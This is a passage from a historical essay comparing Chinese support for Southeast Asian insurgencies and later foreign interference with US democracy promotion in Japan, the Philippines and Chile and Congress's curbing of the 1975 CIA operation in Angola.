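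In *Peking's Support of Insurgencies in Southeast Asia* (1973), the CIA analyst Arthur Cohen dates China's material support later, to the summer of 1967, after rioters in Rangoon had killed 50 to 80 local Chinese and a Chinese aid technician. Lintner considers the riots a convenient excuse for a plan already under way. But before the break, the Chinese party had told officials to "vigorously struggle for Ne Win" and import more from Burma, according to a document at the Wilson Center. The early preparations may therefore have been a reserve option rather than a decision to fight.

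Once China had decided to help the rebels, it sent them assault rifles, rocket launchers, anti-aircraft guns, trucks, rice and kitchen utensils, and it built hydroelectric stations in their territory. Thousands of Chinese volunteers joined the fighting. Most were Red Guards, the young militants of Mao's Cultural Revolution, but some were regular soldiers. Within four years the rebels held about 9,000 square miles along the border. Lintner reckons that no communist movement in Asia outside Indochina received more Chinese weapons.

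China also had a lot of influence over how the rebels fought. Cohen reports that a four-man Chinese army team was posted to their Northeast Command, which had 4,000 to 5,000 fighters. A defector said that every military program needed the team's approval. New units trained at bases in the neighboring Chinese province of Yunnan, and an army hospital there treated the wounded.

In 1971, less than a week after a new Chinese ambassador arrived in Rangoon, a station calling itself the Voice of the People of Burma began broadcasting from Yunnan, supposedly on behalf of the rebels alone. It called for Ne Win's overthrow. The CIA had arranged a similar station for Guatemala in 1954. When Ne Win complained in Beijing that August, Zhou replied that the station was an internal Burmese matter and that China had pledged not to interfere in other countries' affairs. In November the rebels began a siege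 of Kunlong that lasted more than a month, which Cohen calls the biggest engagement in Burma since independence.

### Why Mao kept the rebellions going

China gained little from this war. Burma was nonaligned and had agreed to pay compensation for the riots. The rebellion pushed Ne Win to seek closer relations with Thailand and, for a time, to consider buying Soviet arms. Cohen also found that Chinese officials never offered to stop supporting the rebels in Southeast Asia in return for diplomatic recognition or anything else. They did make such promises in Africa. In 1971 Zhou assured Ethiopia that China would not support Eritrean rebels, and the next year a deputy foreign minister gave Zaire his "word of honor" that China would not interfere there.

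Cohen concluded that Mao wanted to prove, above all to the Soviets, that his model of guerrilla war could succeed, and that he chose countries close enough for China to guide the fighting. If so, Mao put a revolutionary ideal ahead of his country's diplomatic interests. But Cohen had no minutes of Mao's decisions and reached this view mainly by ruling out other motives. Lintner gives more weight to geography, since Burma offers China's inland provinces a route to the Indian Ocean. Cohen also predicted, though, that Mao's successors would probably abandon the policy, and they largely did.

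### Thailand, Malaya and Cambodia

How much China helped the rebels in Thailand is disputed. According to Cohen, about 200 former Chinese soldiers joined them in November 1971. Bergin (2016), in *Defeating an Insurgency*, quotes a senior Thai intelligence official who called China's support minimal, consisting of some money and arms, ideological training for the leaders and a radio station. Bergin writes that China stepped in only when the United States began using Thai airbases for the war in Vietnam, which suggests a security motive. Cohen objects that the rebels' Chinese-run station never broadcast any hint of a settlement if the Americans left.

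China could not easily get weapons to Malaya, but *Red Terror* (Choo, 2022) describes how it sheltered Chin Peng, the leader of the Malayan communists, and urged him to resume the armed struggle he had given up. In 1969 Chin Peng's party began broadcasting from southern China with Chinese equipment. The broadcasts seem to have been dull, and the head of the station's Chinese-language programs later compared them to leftover rice. Party members carried out bombings and assassinations in Malaysia and Singapore in the 1970s.

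The Khmer Rouge were the only movement described here to win power. They ruled Cambodia from 1975 to January 1979 with China as their main foreign backer, and more than 1.5 million people died. After Vietnam drove them out, China kept arming them. *The Long-Drawn Endgame* (2025) describes 30,000 Khmer Rouge troops trying to destabilize the new government in the 1980s with "massive Chinese support." China was supporting an insurgency led by mass murderers, although it could argue that it was defending a sovereign country against invasion. The United States and most of Southeast Asia also opposed the Vietnamese occupation.

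### Vietnam and the retreat from revolution

In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam, calling the war a counterattack in self-defense, and withdrew about a month later after heavy losses on both sides. *The Sino-Vietnamese war (February 1979)* (2025) cites a Beijing official who told the journalist Nayan Chanda that the Politburo had decided in July 1978, before Vietnam invaded Cambodia that December, to "teach Vietnam a lesson" for ingratitude and arrogance. Deng Xiaoping, then emerging as China's leader, reportedly argued that a limited war would show Moscow that China would stand up to it. The invasion violated the principle of non-aggression, but China did not try to install a new government in Hanoi.

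The quarrel with Vietnam also gave Deng a reason to abandon revolutionaries elsewhere. In November 1978 he toured Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore looking for allies. According to The Diplomat (2023), Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, told him the region was worried about China's support for insurgents and its hostile broadcasts. Lee also said that Singapore's neighbors wanted to unite against the "Chinese dragon" rather than the "Russian bear," according to *Friendly panda, fiery dragon* in the South China Morning Post.

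China wound down its support slowly. In 1978 it recalled its volunteers from Burma and made the Burmese party move its central office and radio station out of China. The Burmese communists had congratulated Beijing's radicals on purging Deng in 1976, which made the party easier to abandon. China ended material aid to the Malayan party in about 1980 "in return for enhanced bilateral relations," according to *The Second Emergency (1968-1989)* (2013), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS. The Malayan party's radio station closed in June 1981 on Chinese orders. But The Press reported in *Peking warned* (1981) that China was still refusing to renounce party-to-party support that December. By 1983 China had drastically reduced its aid to insurgents in the region, according to the Library of Congress's *Foreign Relations, 1977-83*.

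China kept up some support for rebels in Burma. The communist rebels it had backed mutinied against their leaders in 1989, and by 2017 one successor force, the United Wa State Army, was better equipped with Chinese weapons than the communists had ever been. Lintner calls this army the stick in China's Burma policy and trade, aid and investment the carrot. By then China was also a major supplier of arms to Burma's military rulers.

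### Emigrants and elections

In recent years China's security agencies have often intervened abroad against individuals. In 2023 a jury in Brooklyn convicted three men over a campaign to force a former Chinese official living in New Jersey to return to China. The plotters had flown his elderly father in from China to persuade him. In December 2024 a New York man pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as a Chinese agent by helping to run an undeclared police station in Manhattan. China has described such offices as volunteer centers that help its citizens with paperwork. Hong Kong's police have offered rewards of HK$1 million for activists living in Britain, the United States and elsewhere.

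China has also interfered in other countries' politics. A Canadian public inquiry reported in January 2025 that China was the most active source of foreign interference in Canada's democratic institutions. It found that interference had not decided which party won the 2019 and 2021 elections, though it may have affected the results in a few districts. In 2023 an Australian court convicted a businessman of preparing to influence a government minister on behalf of the Chinese Communist Party. These operations violated China's promise of non-interference, but they aimed to influence politicians and silence critics rather than overthrow a government.

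### Who wanted the cameras?

In 2019 the political scientist Steven Feldstein found that Chinese firms supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American firms supplied it to 32.

Buyers have had their own reasons to seek these systems. Martin Beraja and three other economists found in 2023 that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. They found no similar pattern for AI bought from the United States. Amnesty International reported in September 2025 that Pakistan, for example, had already built a national internet firewall with technology from a Canadian company before replacing it in 2023 with a system from Geedge Networks, a Chinese firm, that used American and French components.

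Beijing has encouraged the trade, however. Chinese loans helped pay for Ecuador's camera network, and in 2024 China's minister of public security promised to train 3,000 foreign police officers within a year. Subsidies can create some of the demand for a product, so it is hard to separate Beijing's promotion from what buyers already wanted. Still, the evidence fits a government promoting its exporters and its influence better than one trying to convert foreign states to its own system.

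### Checking the two claims

Panickssery's narrower claim holds up fairly well. There is no well-documented case of China organizing a palace coup as the CIA did in Iran, though Chinese archives are too closed for historians to rule one out. The most likely candidate is the attempted coup in Indonesia in 1965, which the South China Morning Post attributes to Chinese influence. The historian Taomo Zhou found in Chinese diplomatic files that the Indonesian communist leader had outlined a plan to Mao that August, but she did not find that Beijing directed it.

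China has tried to overthrow at least one foreign government by covert means, despite claims that it never has. For about a decade, it secretly sent soldiers and arms to a rebel army in Burma and ran a radio station that called for the government's overthrow.

Kissinger's statement is also wrong about the China he first visited in 1971. When a Mexican editor asked Zhou that September about Salvador Allende's election in Chile, Zhou answered, "We do not believe in struggle by the parliamentary method," although Allende's government had recognized Beijing months before. Chinese stations were broadcasting Mao's writings to guerrillas abroad. Kissinger's statement is more accurate about China since Deng, though Xi Jinping said in 2017 that China's path offered a new option for developing countries, and the Chinese party has since paid for a school in Tanzania for officials of six African ruling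 parties. But Xi has also said that China will not export its model, and the six parties chose to send their officials to the school.

### Values, interests or limited power

Under Mao, China's choice of targets depended little on how badly they offended socialist ideals. China backed rebels against Ne Win, who called his government socialist, but made peace with Mobutu Sese Seko, the pro-American dictator of Zaire. It preferred rebels it could control, and the leader of the Burmese exiles lived mostly in Beijing and was close to Mao. But the private record supports an ideological motive. In January 1973 Mao told Mobutu that Zhou had disagreed with Mao's belief in "war" in the Congo and deserved the credit for their friendship. In Southeast Asia, China put revolution ahead of both non-interference and diplomatic advantage until Mao died. Under Deng, its need for allies and trade took priority.

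China has fought no large war since 1979, but border fighting with Vietnam continued through much of the 1980s, and in 1988 Chinese forces killed 64 Vietnamese at a disputed reef. Writing in the newsletter Nonzero in 2026, Robert Wright contrasts China's record with a long list of American attacks. He is right about the contrast but overstates it when he says that China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign nation since 1979.

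Panickssery raises the best objection to attributing this restraint to values: China lacked the navy and bases for distant wars. The United States was similarly limited in 1895, and a European who dismissed it then as a distant country with almost no army would soon have been proved wrong. In the South China Sea, where its power has grown most, China has built military bases on disputed reefs. In 2010 its foreign minister told Southeast Asian governments that China was a big country and they were small ones.

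But weakness cannot fully explain the change, because China intervened more in its neighbors' wars when it was poor. Supporting guerrillas across a land border is cheap, and China could easily afford it today, but it now has more to lose. Its trade with Southeast Asia grew from $2 billion in 1978 to about $515 billion in 2018. Changed interests therefore explain the end of its support for the insurgencies better than principle or weakness does.

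China still interferes when those interests are at stake. In 2024 rebels in Burma, now Myanmar, captured the city of Lashio, which lies on the main trade route to China. Beijing pressed them to give it up, and in April 2025 Chinese monitors watched them hand it back to the military government.

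## Japan, the Philippines and Chile: when the United States supported democracy

The United States has also spread its political system, sometimes to its own disadvantage. After defeating Japan in 1945, it replaced a government dominated by the military with an elected parliament. In February 1986 it withdrew its support from Ferdinand Marcos, the dictator of the Philippines. In 1988 it paid for voter registration drives in Chile that helped remove Augusto Pinochet, whose government it had supported after the 1973 coup.

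American support for democracy in these cases has three plausible explanations. American leaders may have believed in democracy and acted on that belief. Congress and the public may have pushed them to support it. Or the leaders may have decided that a dictator had become a danger to American interests and that an elected successor would be friendly.

These motives can coexist, but they predict different behavior. Officials acting from conviction would press secure dictators as well as vulnerable ones, and accept election winners they dislike. Officials giving in to Congress would act after votes and hearings, and do little more than Congress demands. Officials trying to limit their losses would act when the dictator weakens, and care a great deal about who succeeds him.

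### A constitution drafted in nine days

In the Potsdam Declaration of July 1945, the Allies required Japan to establish freedom of speech, religion and thought, and promised to withdraw their troops once it had met their terms. General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation, gave women the vote and legalized trade unions. His land reform made landlords sell land to their tenants, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from nearly half to about a tenth.

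Early in 1946 the Japanese cabinet proposed only modest changes to the old constitution, so MacArthur told his own staff to write a new one. They began on February 4, according to minutes kept by Japan's National Diet Library, and finished on February 12. *Comments on the Document "Gist of the Revision of the Constitution"* (National Diet Library, 1946), a top-secret memorandum from February 12, assessed the cabinet's proposal and began by quoting the Potsdam promises. In this case American officials used the same language in private as in public.

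Japan's constitution took effect on May 3, 1947. In the preamble, the Japanese people proclaim that "sovereign power resides with the people" (Project Gutenberg, *The Constitution of Japan, 1946*, 1946). The articles reduced the emperor to a symbol, gave husbands and wives equal rights, and renounced war. An elected parliament had debated and amended the text, and the lower house had passed it by 421 votes to 8.

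The Americans hid their part in drafting Japan's postwar constitution. They drew on a secret policy paper from Washington, the State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's *Reform of the Japanese Governmental System* (1946), which was to be kept from the press so that publicity would not impede reform. Occupation censors stopped newspapers from reporting who had written the draft, even though it banned censorship. The concealment served a democratic aim, but it also denied Japanese voters a fact they might have wanted to know.

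American interests were involved too. MacArthur wanted to disarm a recent enemy, and to finish the constitution before the Far Eastern Commission, an Allied body that included the Soviet Union, could interfere. He also wanted to keep the emperor on the throne, and had warned Washington that he might need to ask for a million troops if the emperor were tried. But disarming Japan did not require equal rights for wives or collective bargaining for workers, so those clauses are good evidence of conviction. Public pressure explains little, since there was no popular campaign for Japanese women's rights, and a third of Americans in a June 1945 Gallup poll wanted to execute the emperor.

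The reforms soon produced results that Washington had reason to regret. The Socialists won the most seats in the April 1947 election, and MacArthur accepted their leader, Tetsu Katayama, as prime minister. By 1953 the United States wanted Japan to rearm, and Vice President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo that disarming the country had been a mistake.

### Recovery before reform

The occupation's priorities changed between 1947 and 1948, as the Cold War intensified and American taxpayers kept paying to support Japan. In a San Francisco speech, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall called the responsibility and cost of occupation one of the most disappointing aspects of victory (*Speech by Kenneth C. Royall, Secretary of the Army*, 1948). Two weeks later, the American representative on the Far Eastern Commission asked the commission to support a program to make Japan's economy self-supporting (statement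 published by the Office of the Historian).

Under the new priorities, some of the people whom the occupation had removed returned to public life. MacArthur had barred about 200,000 people for their part in militarism. In January 1948 a critic inside the American government argued that this purge was making enemies of potential friends and depriving the economy of capable people (Office of the Historian, 1948). The critic also thought that punishing people whose only crime was wartime service violated the new constitution's civil rights. This civil rights objection was fair, and it also supported what the security establishment already wanted.

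George Kennan, by then the State Department's chief policy planner, visited Japan that March. His report led to NSC 13/2, which President Truman approved on October 9. As the National Diet Library's *Shift in Occupation Policy* (2006) explains, it recommended keeping long-term control of Okinawa, enlarging the naval base at Yokosuka, strengthening the police and rehabilitating former politicians and businessmen. By December Washington was sending MacArthur specific changes to the purge. In 1949 and 1950 some 20,000 suspected communists lost their jobs in a second purge.

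Although the United States stopped extending democracy in Japan, it did not abolish the elections it had introduced. The occupation of most of Japan ended in 1952, but American troops stayed under a security treaty, and the United States governed Okinawa until 1972.

### Secret money for Japanese politicians

The State Department has acknowledged four covert programs to influence Japanese politics between 1958 and 1968. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the Eisenhower administration feared that left-wing gains would strengthen neutralism and eventually produce a leftist government. Before the May 1958 parliamentary election, it authorized the CIA to give money and electoral advice to a few pro-American conservatives. The CIA told them only that American businessmen were helping. The prime minister then, Nobusuke Kishi, had spent three years in an occupation prison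 as a suspected war criminal.

In 1959 the administration approved a second program, to split moderates from the leftist opposition and create a more "responsible" rival to the conservatives. It spent $75,000 on this in 1960, when moderate Socialists founded their own party. A broader program of propaganda and social action cost $450,000 in 1964. President Johnson's officials ended the party subsidies early that year because Japanese politics had become more stable and the subsidies were not worth the risk of exposure.

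It is unclear how much the conservatives received, because the State Department calls the support modest but gives no total. According to Deseret News' *CIA spent millions to back right wing in Japan, ex-agents say* (1994), retired intelligence officers and diplomats said the CIA had spent millions on the Liberal Democratic Party, which governed Japan for 38 years. The volume in which the government admitted the outline of this support was nearly ready for more than seven years while intelligence officials objected to a handful of documents, according to History News Network's *Controversial FRUS Volume on Japan Finally Published*.

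Some officials also wanted to use the Liberal Democratic Party to influence a legislative election in Okinawa. In a document posted by George Washington University, Edwin Reischauer, the American ambassador, recommended letting the party handle the money "in the most effective way." He feared that losing the election would make it harder for Tokyo to tolerate the American bases in Okinawa. He also warned of a "serious blow-up" if the United States was caught.

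The money may not have changed who governed Japan, since the conservatives were popular and the economy was booming. But the programs show that when free voters might choose neutrality, American officials kept the elections and secretly funded the side they preferred. They had decided that democracy was worth keeping if the results were acceptable. This was much milder than what they did in Guatemala, but because the funding was secret, the Japanese public had no way to object.

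### Reagan's campaign for democracy

Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 intending to be kinder to anticommunist dictators than Jimmy Carter had been. Jeane Kirkpatrick, his ambassador to the United Nations, had argued in 1979 that friendly autocracies were less repressive than communist ones and more likely to become democracies. In June 1982, however, Reagan promised the British Parliament that he would support democracy around the world. He was speaking mainly about the Soviet Union, but officials who disliked right-wing dictators could now quote the speech.

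Congress created the National Endowment for Democracy in 1983 to carry out part of this program. The House had voted only 215 to 194 to keep it in the bill, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 174* (1983). The Endowment is a private foundation that spends public money, mostly through institutes linked to the two main parties, the trade unions and the Chamber of Commerce. In its first three years it sent $53.7 million to foreign parties, unions, newspapers and other groups, according to a press report held by the Reagan Library (2025). Allen Weinstein, who helped set it up, said in 1991 that the CIA had done much of the same work covertly 25 years earlier.

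Open funding let Congress, journalists and foreign voters see who was paying, which the Japanese had been unable to do, but it did not make the Endowment neutral. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Fund Gives $433,000 to Opponents of Costa Rica Leader's Policies* reported on a grant, proposed by the Republican institute, to a conservative group in Costa Rica, which was already a stable democracy. Costa Rica's president, Óscar Arias, had resisted Reagan's policy in Central America. Carl Gershman, the Endowment's president, replied that the project broke no rule against direct involvement in partisan politics.

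Nicaragua is a more serious objection. The left-wing Sandinistas won an election there in 1984, which part of the opposition boycotted. Washington refused to recognize the result, and Reagan was already arming rebels against them. In 1989 Congress gave the Endowment $5 million for Nicaragua's next election, five times what it had set aside for Chile's plebiscite. Because much of the money went directly to the coalition opposing the Sandinistas, the historian Mara Sankey concludes in *The NED in Action* (U.S. Studies Online) that the aim was to remove them rather than to ensure a fair vote.

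### Marcos and the bases

Marcos won the Philippine presidency in a free election in 1965, declared martial law in 1972 and jailed his opponents. The United States kept supporting him because it had a large air base at Clark and a naval base at Subic Bay. In January 1979 the Carter administration, which had made human rights a theme of its foreign policy, promised its best effort to provide $500 million over five years in connection with the bases, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Key Role of U.S. Bases in the Philippines* recounts. In 1981 Vice President George Bush toasted Marcos in Manila and praised his adherence to democratic principles.

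In August 1983 a gunman killed Benigno Aquino, Marcos's main rival, at Manila airport as soldiers led him off his plane. Protests spread and money left the country. The White House's *United States Policy Towards the Philippines* (1984) ordered a policy review, partly because the New People's Army, a communist guerrilla force, was growing too. Admiral William Crowe, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, recalled in an interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *In Our Image* that he wrote in 1984 that Marcos was incapable of making the decisions the country needed, largely out of vanity.

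The White House's *United States Policy Towards the Philippines* (1985), a secret directive from Reagan dated February 20, stated, "Our goal is not to replace the current leadership of the Philippines." Reagan wanted Marcos to revive democratic institutions, open up the economy and appoint professional officers who could fight the guerrillas. He called access to the bases "of prime importance" and wanted to avoid a collapse like Nicaragua's in 1979, when the Sandinistas overthrew the Somoza family. He offered to increase aid, with $195 million in security assistance for the next fiscal year, and planned to withdraw the increase if Marcos did not reform.

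Democracy was therefore one of his aims a year before Marcos fell, but he valued it partly as a means to stability. A July 1985 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past described clean elections as a way both to defeat the insurgents and to win the approval of Congress.

Late in 1985 Marcos called an early election, and Aquino's widow, Corazon, ran against him. American officials publicly promised to work with whoever won. Privately, according to a report from the National Library of New Zealand, key officials expected Marcos to win but thought the country could not recover while he stayed in power. They hoped his poor health would soon end his rule.

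### Reagan's sixteen days

Filipinos voted on February 7, 1986. Government supporters bought votes, stole ballot boxes and killed opponents, and computer operators walked out of the official count because its figures did not match their own. On February 11, Reagan suggested that both sides might have cheated. Four days later, after hearing from a team of American observers led by Senator Richard Lugar, the White House put most of the blame on the ruling party. On February 19, the Senate voted 85 to 9 to condemn the fraud.

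Reagan still did not ask Marcos to leave. On February 22 the defense minister, Juan Ponce Enrile, and General Fidel Ramos rebelled, and huge crowds surrounded their camps to protect them. The next day Reagan signed a directive, *Philippines* (White House, 1986), which called the split in the army the "latest and most serious institutional rupture." Reagan asked Marcos how he proposed to hand over power, threatened to end military aid if Marcos attacked the rebels, and offered him safety in the United States.

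*Philippines crisis took U.S. by surprise* (The Press, 1986) reports that American officials had ruled out staging a coup themselves. One of them said, "We're not in that business any more." On February 25 the United States recognized Aquino as president, and American aircraft took Marcos out of the country. Correspondence in the Reagan Library shows that the administration later asked Marcos to repay $19,971 for telephone calls and $39,101 for shopping at military stores.

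The timing favors the third explanation. Reagan had good evidence of fraud for more than a week, but he acted only when the army divided and Marcos could no longer keep order. Congress also influenced the outcome, because it controlled the aid and was close to cutting it off. The diplomats and senators who had pushed for a fair count probably felt more conviction than Reagan did. By then Filipinos had done most of what was needed to remove Marcos, but Reagan could still have supported him in a bloody attack on the rebels, and he used American aid to discourage one.

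Aquino was a far better outcome for the United States than the communists would have been. She was a devout Catholic from a landowning family who had promised during the campaign to honor the bases agreement until it expired in 1991. She still posed some risk to Washington because some of her allies wanted the bases gone. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. and the Philippines* warned after the vote that radicals might take over her movement.

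### Why Washington turned against Pinochet

Chile is harder to explain as a case of cutting losses, because Pinochet was in no danger of falling. In November 1981, Reagan's envoy Vernon Walters had a friendly talk with Pinochet about the administration's effort to repeal congressional restrictions on Chile, according to a cable published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1981). Walters advised him not to give his enemies in the United States more ammunition while the repeal was going through the House.

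Mass protests in Chile from 1983 and the return of elected governments in neighboring countries changed some minds at the State Department. In December 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz sent Harry Barnes to Santiago as ambassador with written instructions, which the National Security Archive has published. Shultz wrote that the United States had to remain true to its democratic values, and that its interests were best served by the quick, orderly restoration of democracy and by limiting the influence of the Chilean Communist Party. He also told Barnes to insist that the Chilean government stop torturing people.

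Shultz believed that these aims supported each other. Pinochet seemed likely to try to stay in power past 1989, and officials feared that his stubbornness was driving moderates out of politics and helping the violent left gain recruits. In the Gulf Times article *US considered offering asylum to Pinochet*, Peter Kornbluh said that an asset like Pinochet became a liability when he could no longer stop the left.

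Reagan was less sure. At a National Security Council meeting in November 1986, he suggested a state visit for Pinochet, and Shultz objected, "He has done monstrous things," according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War*. At another meeting, recorded in a second entry in *Cold War*, Reagan described his vision of a democratic Western Hemisphere, and he was probably sincere both times. In October 1987 Shultz gave him another reason to break with Pinochet, telling him that the CIA had strong evidence of Pinochet's leading role in the murder of Orlando Letelier in Washington, according to History News Network's *Secret CIA Report*.

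Congress had been pressing the administration for years, with some effect. The administration had generally supported international loans to Chile, but abstained in early 1985 during a state of siege. By July 1986 officials were considering voting against the loans, according to The Press (1986). In December 1987 Congress set aside $1 million for the Chilean opposition, and the administration revoked Chile's trade preferences. But Shultz's instructions to Barnes predate these steps and went further than was needed to avoid trouble with Congress.

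### The plebiscite of October 1988

Pinochet's 1980 constitution required a yes-or-no vote in 1988 on whether the junta's candidate, who turned out to be Pinochet, should rule for the next eight years. The Endowment added $360,000 to the $1 million from Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Dollars Are Again a Factor in Chile Politics* (1988). Kornbluh (2013), in *Oscars*, reports about $1.6 million from the Democratic Party's institute alone. The money paid for registration drives, opinion polls, media advice and a parallel vote count to detect fraud. American consultants wrote a 194-page registration manual, and more than seven million Chileans registered.

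The opposition estimated that the government was outspending it 30 to 1. Genaro Arriagada, who ran the "No" campaign, said it had accepted American money because the money was not secret. The newspaper *El Mercurio*, which the CIA had subsidized to oppose Allende, complained that the Endowment was interfering in Chilean politics.

On September 30 Barnes warned Washington that Pinochet might stage a coup if he was losing. Barnes's sources said Pinochet planned to rely on fraud if the vote was close and on violence if defeat was clear. American diplomats told the junta, the ministries and Pinochet himself that canceling the vote would seriously damage relations. American officers warned their Chilean contacts, and the British passed on similar messages at Washington's request. The CIA's station chief warned the secret police not to annul the vote, although in 1970 the agency had promised Chilean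 officers American support for keeping an elected president out of office.

Pinochet lost on October 5 by 54.7 percent to 43 percent. That night his government announced that he was ahead and stopped releasing regular results. According to a CIA informant, the plan was to provoke clashes that would justify calling in the army, but the police refused to let crowds into the center of Santiago. At one in the morning Pinochet asked the junta for emergency powers. General Fernando Matthei, the air force commander, told him that he had had his chance and lost, and the other members also refused. The American warnings may have strengthened their resolve, but the papers released by the National Security Archive do not show how much.

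History News Network's *The Untold Story of How the Reagan Administration Got Rid of Pinochet* argues that none of this reflected a principled commitment to democracy. In its account, Washington wanted a government of the center and right, and pressed the opposition to accept Pinochet's constitution and an amnesty for the armed forces. Sankey offers some support for this view, noting that the Endowment funded a small anticommunist union federation instead of a larger, more militant one. The criticism is persuasive about whom Washington preferred, but it understates the risk officials took, since they could not control how seven million people voted and the winning coalition included Socialists from Allende's old party.

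### Applying the tests to friendly dictators

American officials did not decide which countries to push toward democracy by how repressive their governments were. They could remake Japan because they had defeated it. In the 1980s they pressed Marcos and Pinochet much harder than Suharto, Indonesia's president, who had come to power amid the killing of at least half a million people. Reagan met Suharto in Bali two months after Marcos fell. Suharto was anticommunist and firmly in control, so a wish to drop allies who had become liabilities explains the difference better than a commitment to democracy does. Congress also paid Suharto less attention, which fits the explanation that congressional pressure shaped American policy.

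The way the successors came to power is better evidence that the United States valued democracy. Washington had picked Zahedi and Castillo Armas before each took power, but voters chose Aquino and Patricio Aylwin, the Christian Democrat who won Chile's presidency in 1989. American officials knew both were likely to be friendly. In private they discussed democracy far more than they had when discussing Iran, though usually along with military bases or communism. Shultz's letter to Barnes would be hard to explain if officials had invoked democracy only to win public support.

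Ideals and interests rarely conflicted directly in these cases, because officials came to think that free elections would serve both. When the two did conflict, in Japan in 1958 and the Philippines in early 1985, Washington put alignment and stability first. A harder test came in September 1991, when the Philippine Senate rejected a new bases treaty by 12 votes to 11, against Aquino's wishes. The Americans accepted the elected body's decision and left Subic Bay, a major base, the following year. By the time of the vote, however, the Soviet Union was collapsing and a volcanic eruption had buried Clark in ash, so the United States was giving up much less than it would have in 1985.

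## Angola in 1975: when Congress stopped a covert war

In December 1975 the Senate voted to cut off money for a CIA operation in Angola that President Ford wanted to expand. Legislators ended this operation in the middle of the war, whereas presidents had begun and ended the earlier covert operations largely as they liked.

The US Constitution allows the government to spend only money that Congress has appropriated by law. That rule expresses an ideal about how Americans govern themselves, not a commitment to Angolans. But if it can restrain the security establishment from within, it may protect foreigners whom American promises of self-determination failed to protect.

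### Who was supposed to be watching

For the CIA's first quarter century, a few senior members of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees were almost the only legislators who heard about its operations, and most of them preferred not to ask. In 1956 the Senate voted 59 to 27 against Mike Mansfield's proposal for a joint committee on intelligence. *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress* (Nedal and Schramm 2025) quotes a memorandum from that year in which Allen Dulles opposed the idea, warning that such a committee would want to know the policy behind each operation, which would draw in the State Department and the White House.

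In December 1974, after newspapers had revealed the CIA's operations in Chile, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment. It barred the agency from spending money on a covert operation unless the president found it important to national security and reported it "in a timely fashion" to the six relevant committees, which covered armed services, foreign affairs and appropriations in each chamber. The committees could not veto an operation, but dozens of legislators could now leak it or denounce it in a speech. That month *The New York Times* also reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and in January 1975 the Senate set up the Church Committee to investigate. The House soon had its own investigation under Otis Pike.

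### A program its managers doubted

Portugal's dictatorship fell in April 1974, and the new government agreed to give up Angola. Three armed movements wanted to rule it: Agostinho Neto's Marxist MPLA, which had Soviet and Cuban help, and two anticommunist groups, Holden Roberto's FNLA and Jonas Savimbi's UNITA. In January 1975 all three signed the Alvor Agreement, which provided for a shared interim government and then an election. Washington publicly endorsed the agreement. Less than a week later, according to Peace History's *How the US Sabotaged Angola’s Independence, 1975*, the CIA resumed secret aid to the FNLA.

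By June the agreement was collapsing and the MPLA was winning. Kissinger wanted a much larger program, although Ford Library's *Talking Points for Secretary Kissinger* (1975), prepared for a National Security Council meeting on June 27, described American interests in Angola as "important but by no means vital." He argued that a Soviet success so soon after the fall of South Vietnam would make the United States look weak everywhere. William Colby, the CIA's director, replied that Moscow would match whatever Washington sent, and said he feared a leak. Ford told him, "We can't sit here and worry about six Committees if we do what's right."

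In July, before the 40 Committee had met, Ford told Kissinger to steer it toward a minimum sum, according to a record of their conversation published by the State Department. At the meeting, a senior diplomat, Joseph Sisco, said that Angola was "simply not important enough." Nathaniel Davis, who had opposed paying private groups when he was ambassador to Chile, now ran the State Department's Africa bureau. He argued for diplomacy and offered his resignation when Ford overruled him.

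Ford approved the operation, code-named IAFEATURE, that month. Its budget rose from $6 million to $25 million by August, according to *The Limits of Covert Action in an Election Year* (Robb, 2024). The CIA had to send its supplies through Zaire and was not supposed to operate inside Angola. Colby wanted to give the two movements cash and let them buy their own weapons, because this would "keep Congress off our backs." In September he told Kissinger that the agency could easily have won in 1960 but could not now, "because we have to tip-toe through the tulips with Congress." Congress was therefore limiting the operation months before voting on it.

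### South African and Cuban troops

In October a South African force invaded Angola to fight the MPLA. Cuba, which until then had mainly trained MPLA soldiers, began sending combat troops in November, and they stopped the South African advance. The MPLA held Luanda, the capital, and declared independence there on November 11.

American officials later presented their program as an answer to the Cuban army. Buncombe (2002) reported in *CIA 'ran covert missions' to stop Communist coup* that declassified documents contradict this. The American program was months old when the Cuban combat troops arrived. The MPLA was already receiving Soviet arms and Cuban instructors, which gave Ford something real to respond to, but the public heard a different account.

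The South African invasion hurt Ford politically more than the Cuban one helped him. South Africa's white government denied the vote to its black majority, and Americans could now see their government fighting on the same side. Robb finds that Washington chose not to "discourage" the South Africans, as long as the connection stayed hidden.

### Secret briefings and a public vote

The administration did brief Congress, and for months little happened. On July 28 Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, spent an hour and three-quarters in closed session with the Senate's Africa subcommittee. Ingersoll (1975) reported to Kissinger in a cable, *SFRC Subcommittee Hearing on Angola*, that only the chairman, Dick Clark of Iowa, stayed throughout. Four other senators, including Joe Biden, attended part of the session.

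The 40 Committee's minutes for December 11, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1975), show that officials were still comfortable. Colby had told a House appropriations panel that he was spending money on Angola and might want more. He had expected "to be ridden out on a rail" and was surprised at how mild the members were. The briefings were not always candid. When a Pentagon official asked a State Department colleague whether he told congressmen that American help went through Zaire, the colleague answered, "I fuzz that over." Colby said he had assured Congress that the United States was not collaborating with another party to the war, whose name is censored but was evidently South Africa. Shortly afterward, the committee discussed getting fuel to the same party through Zaire's president, Mobutu. John Stockwell, who ran the CIA's Angola task force, wrote in *In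 Search of Enemies* (1978) that agency officers had also trained fighters inside Angola, contrary to what Congress was told.

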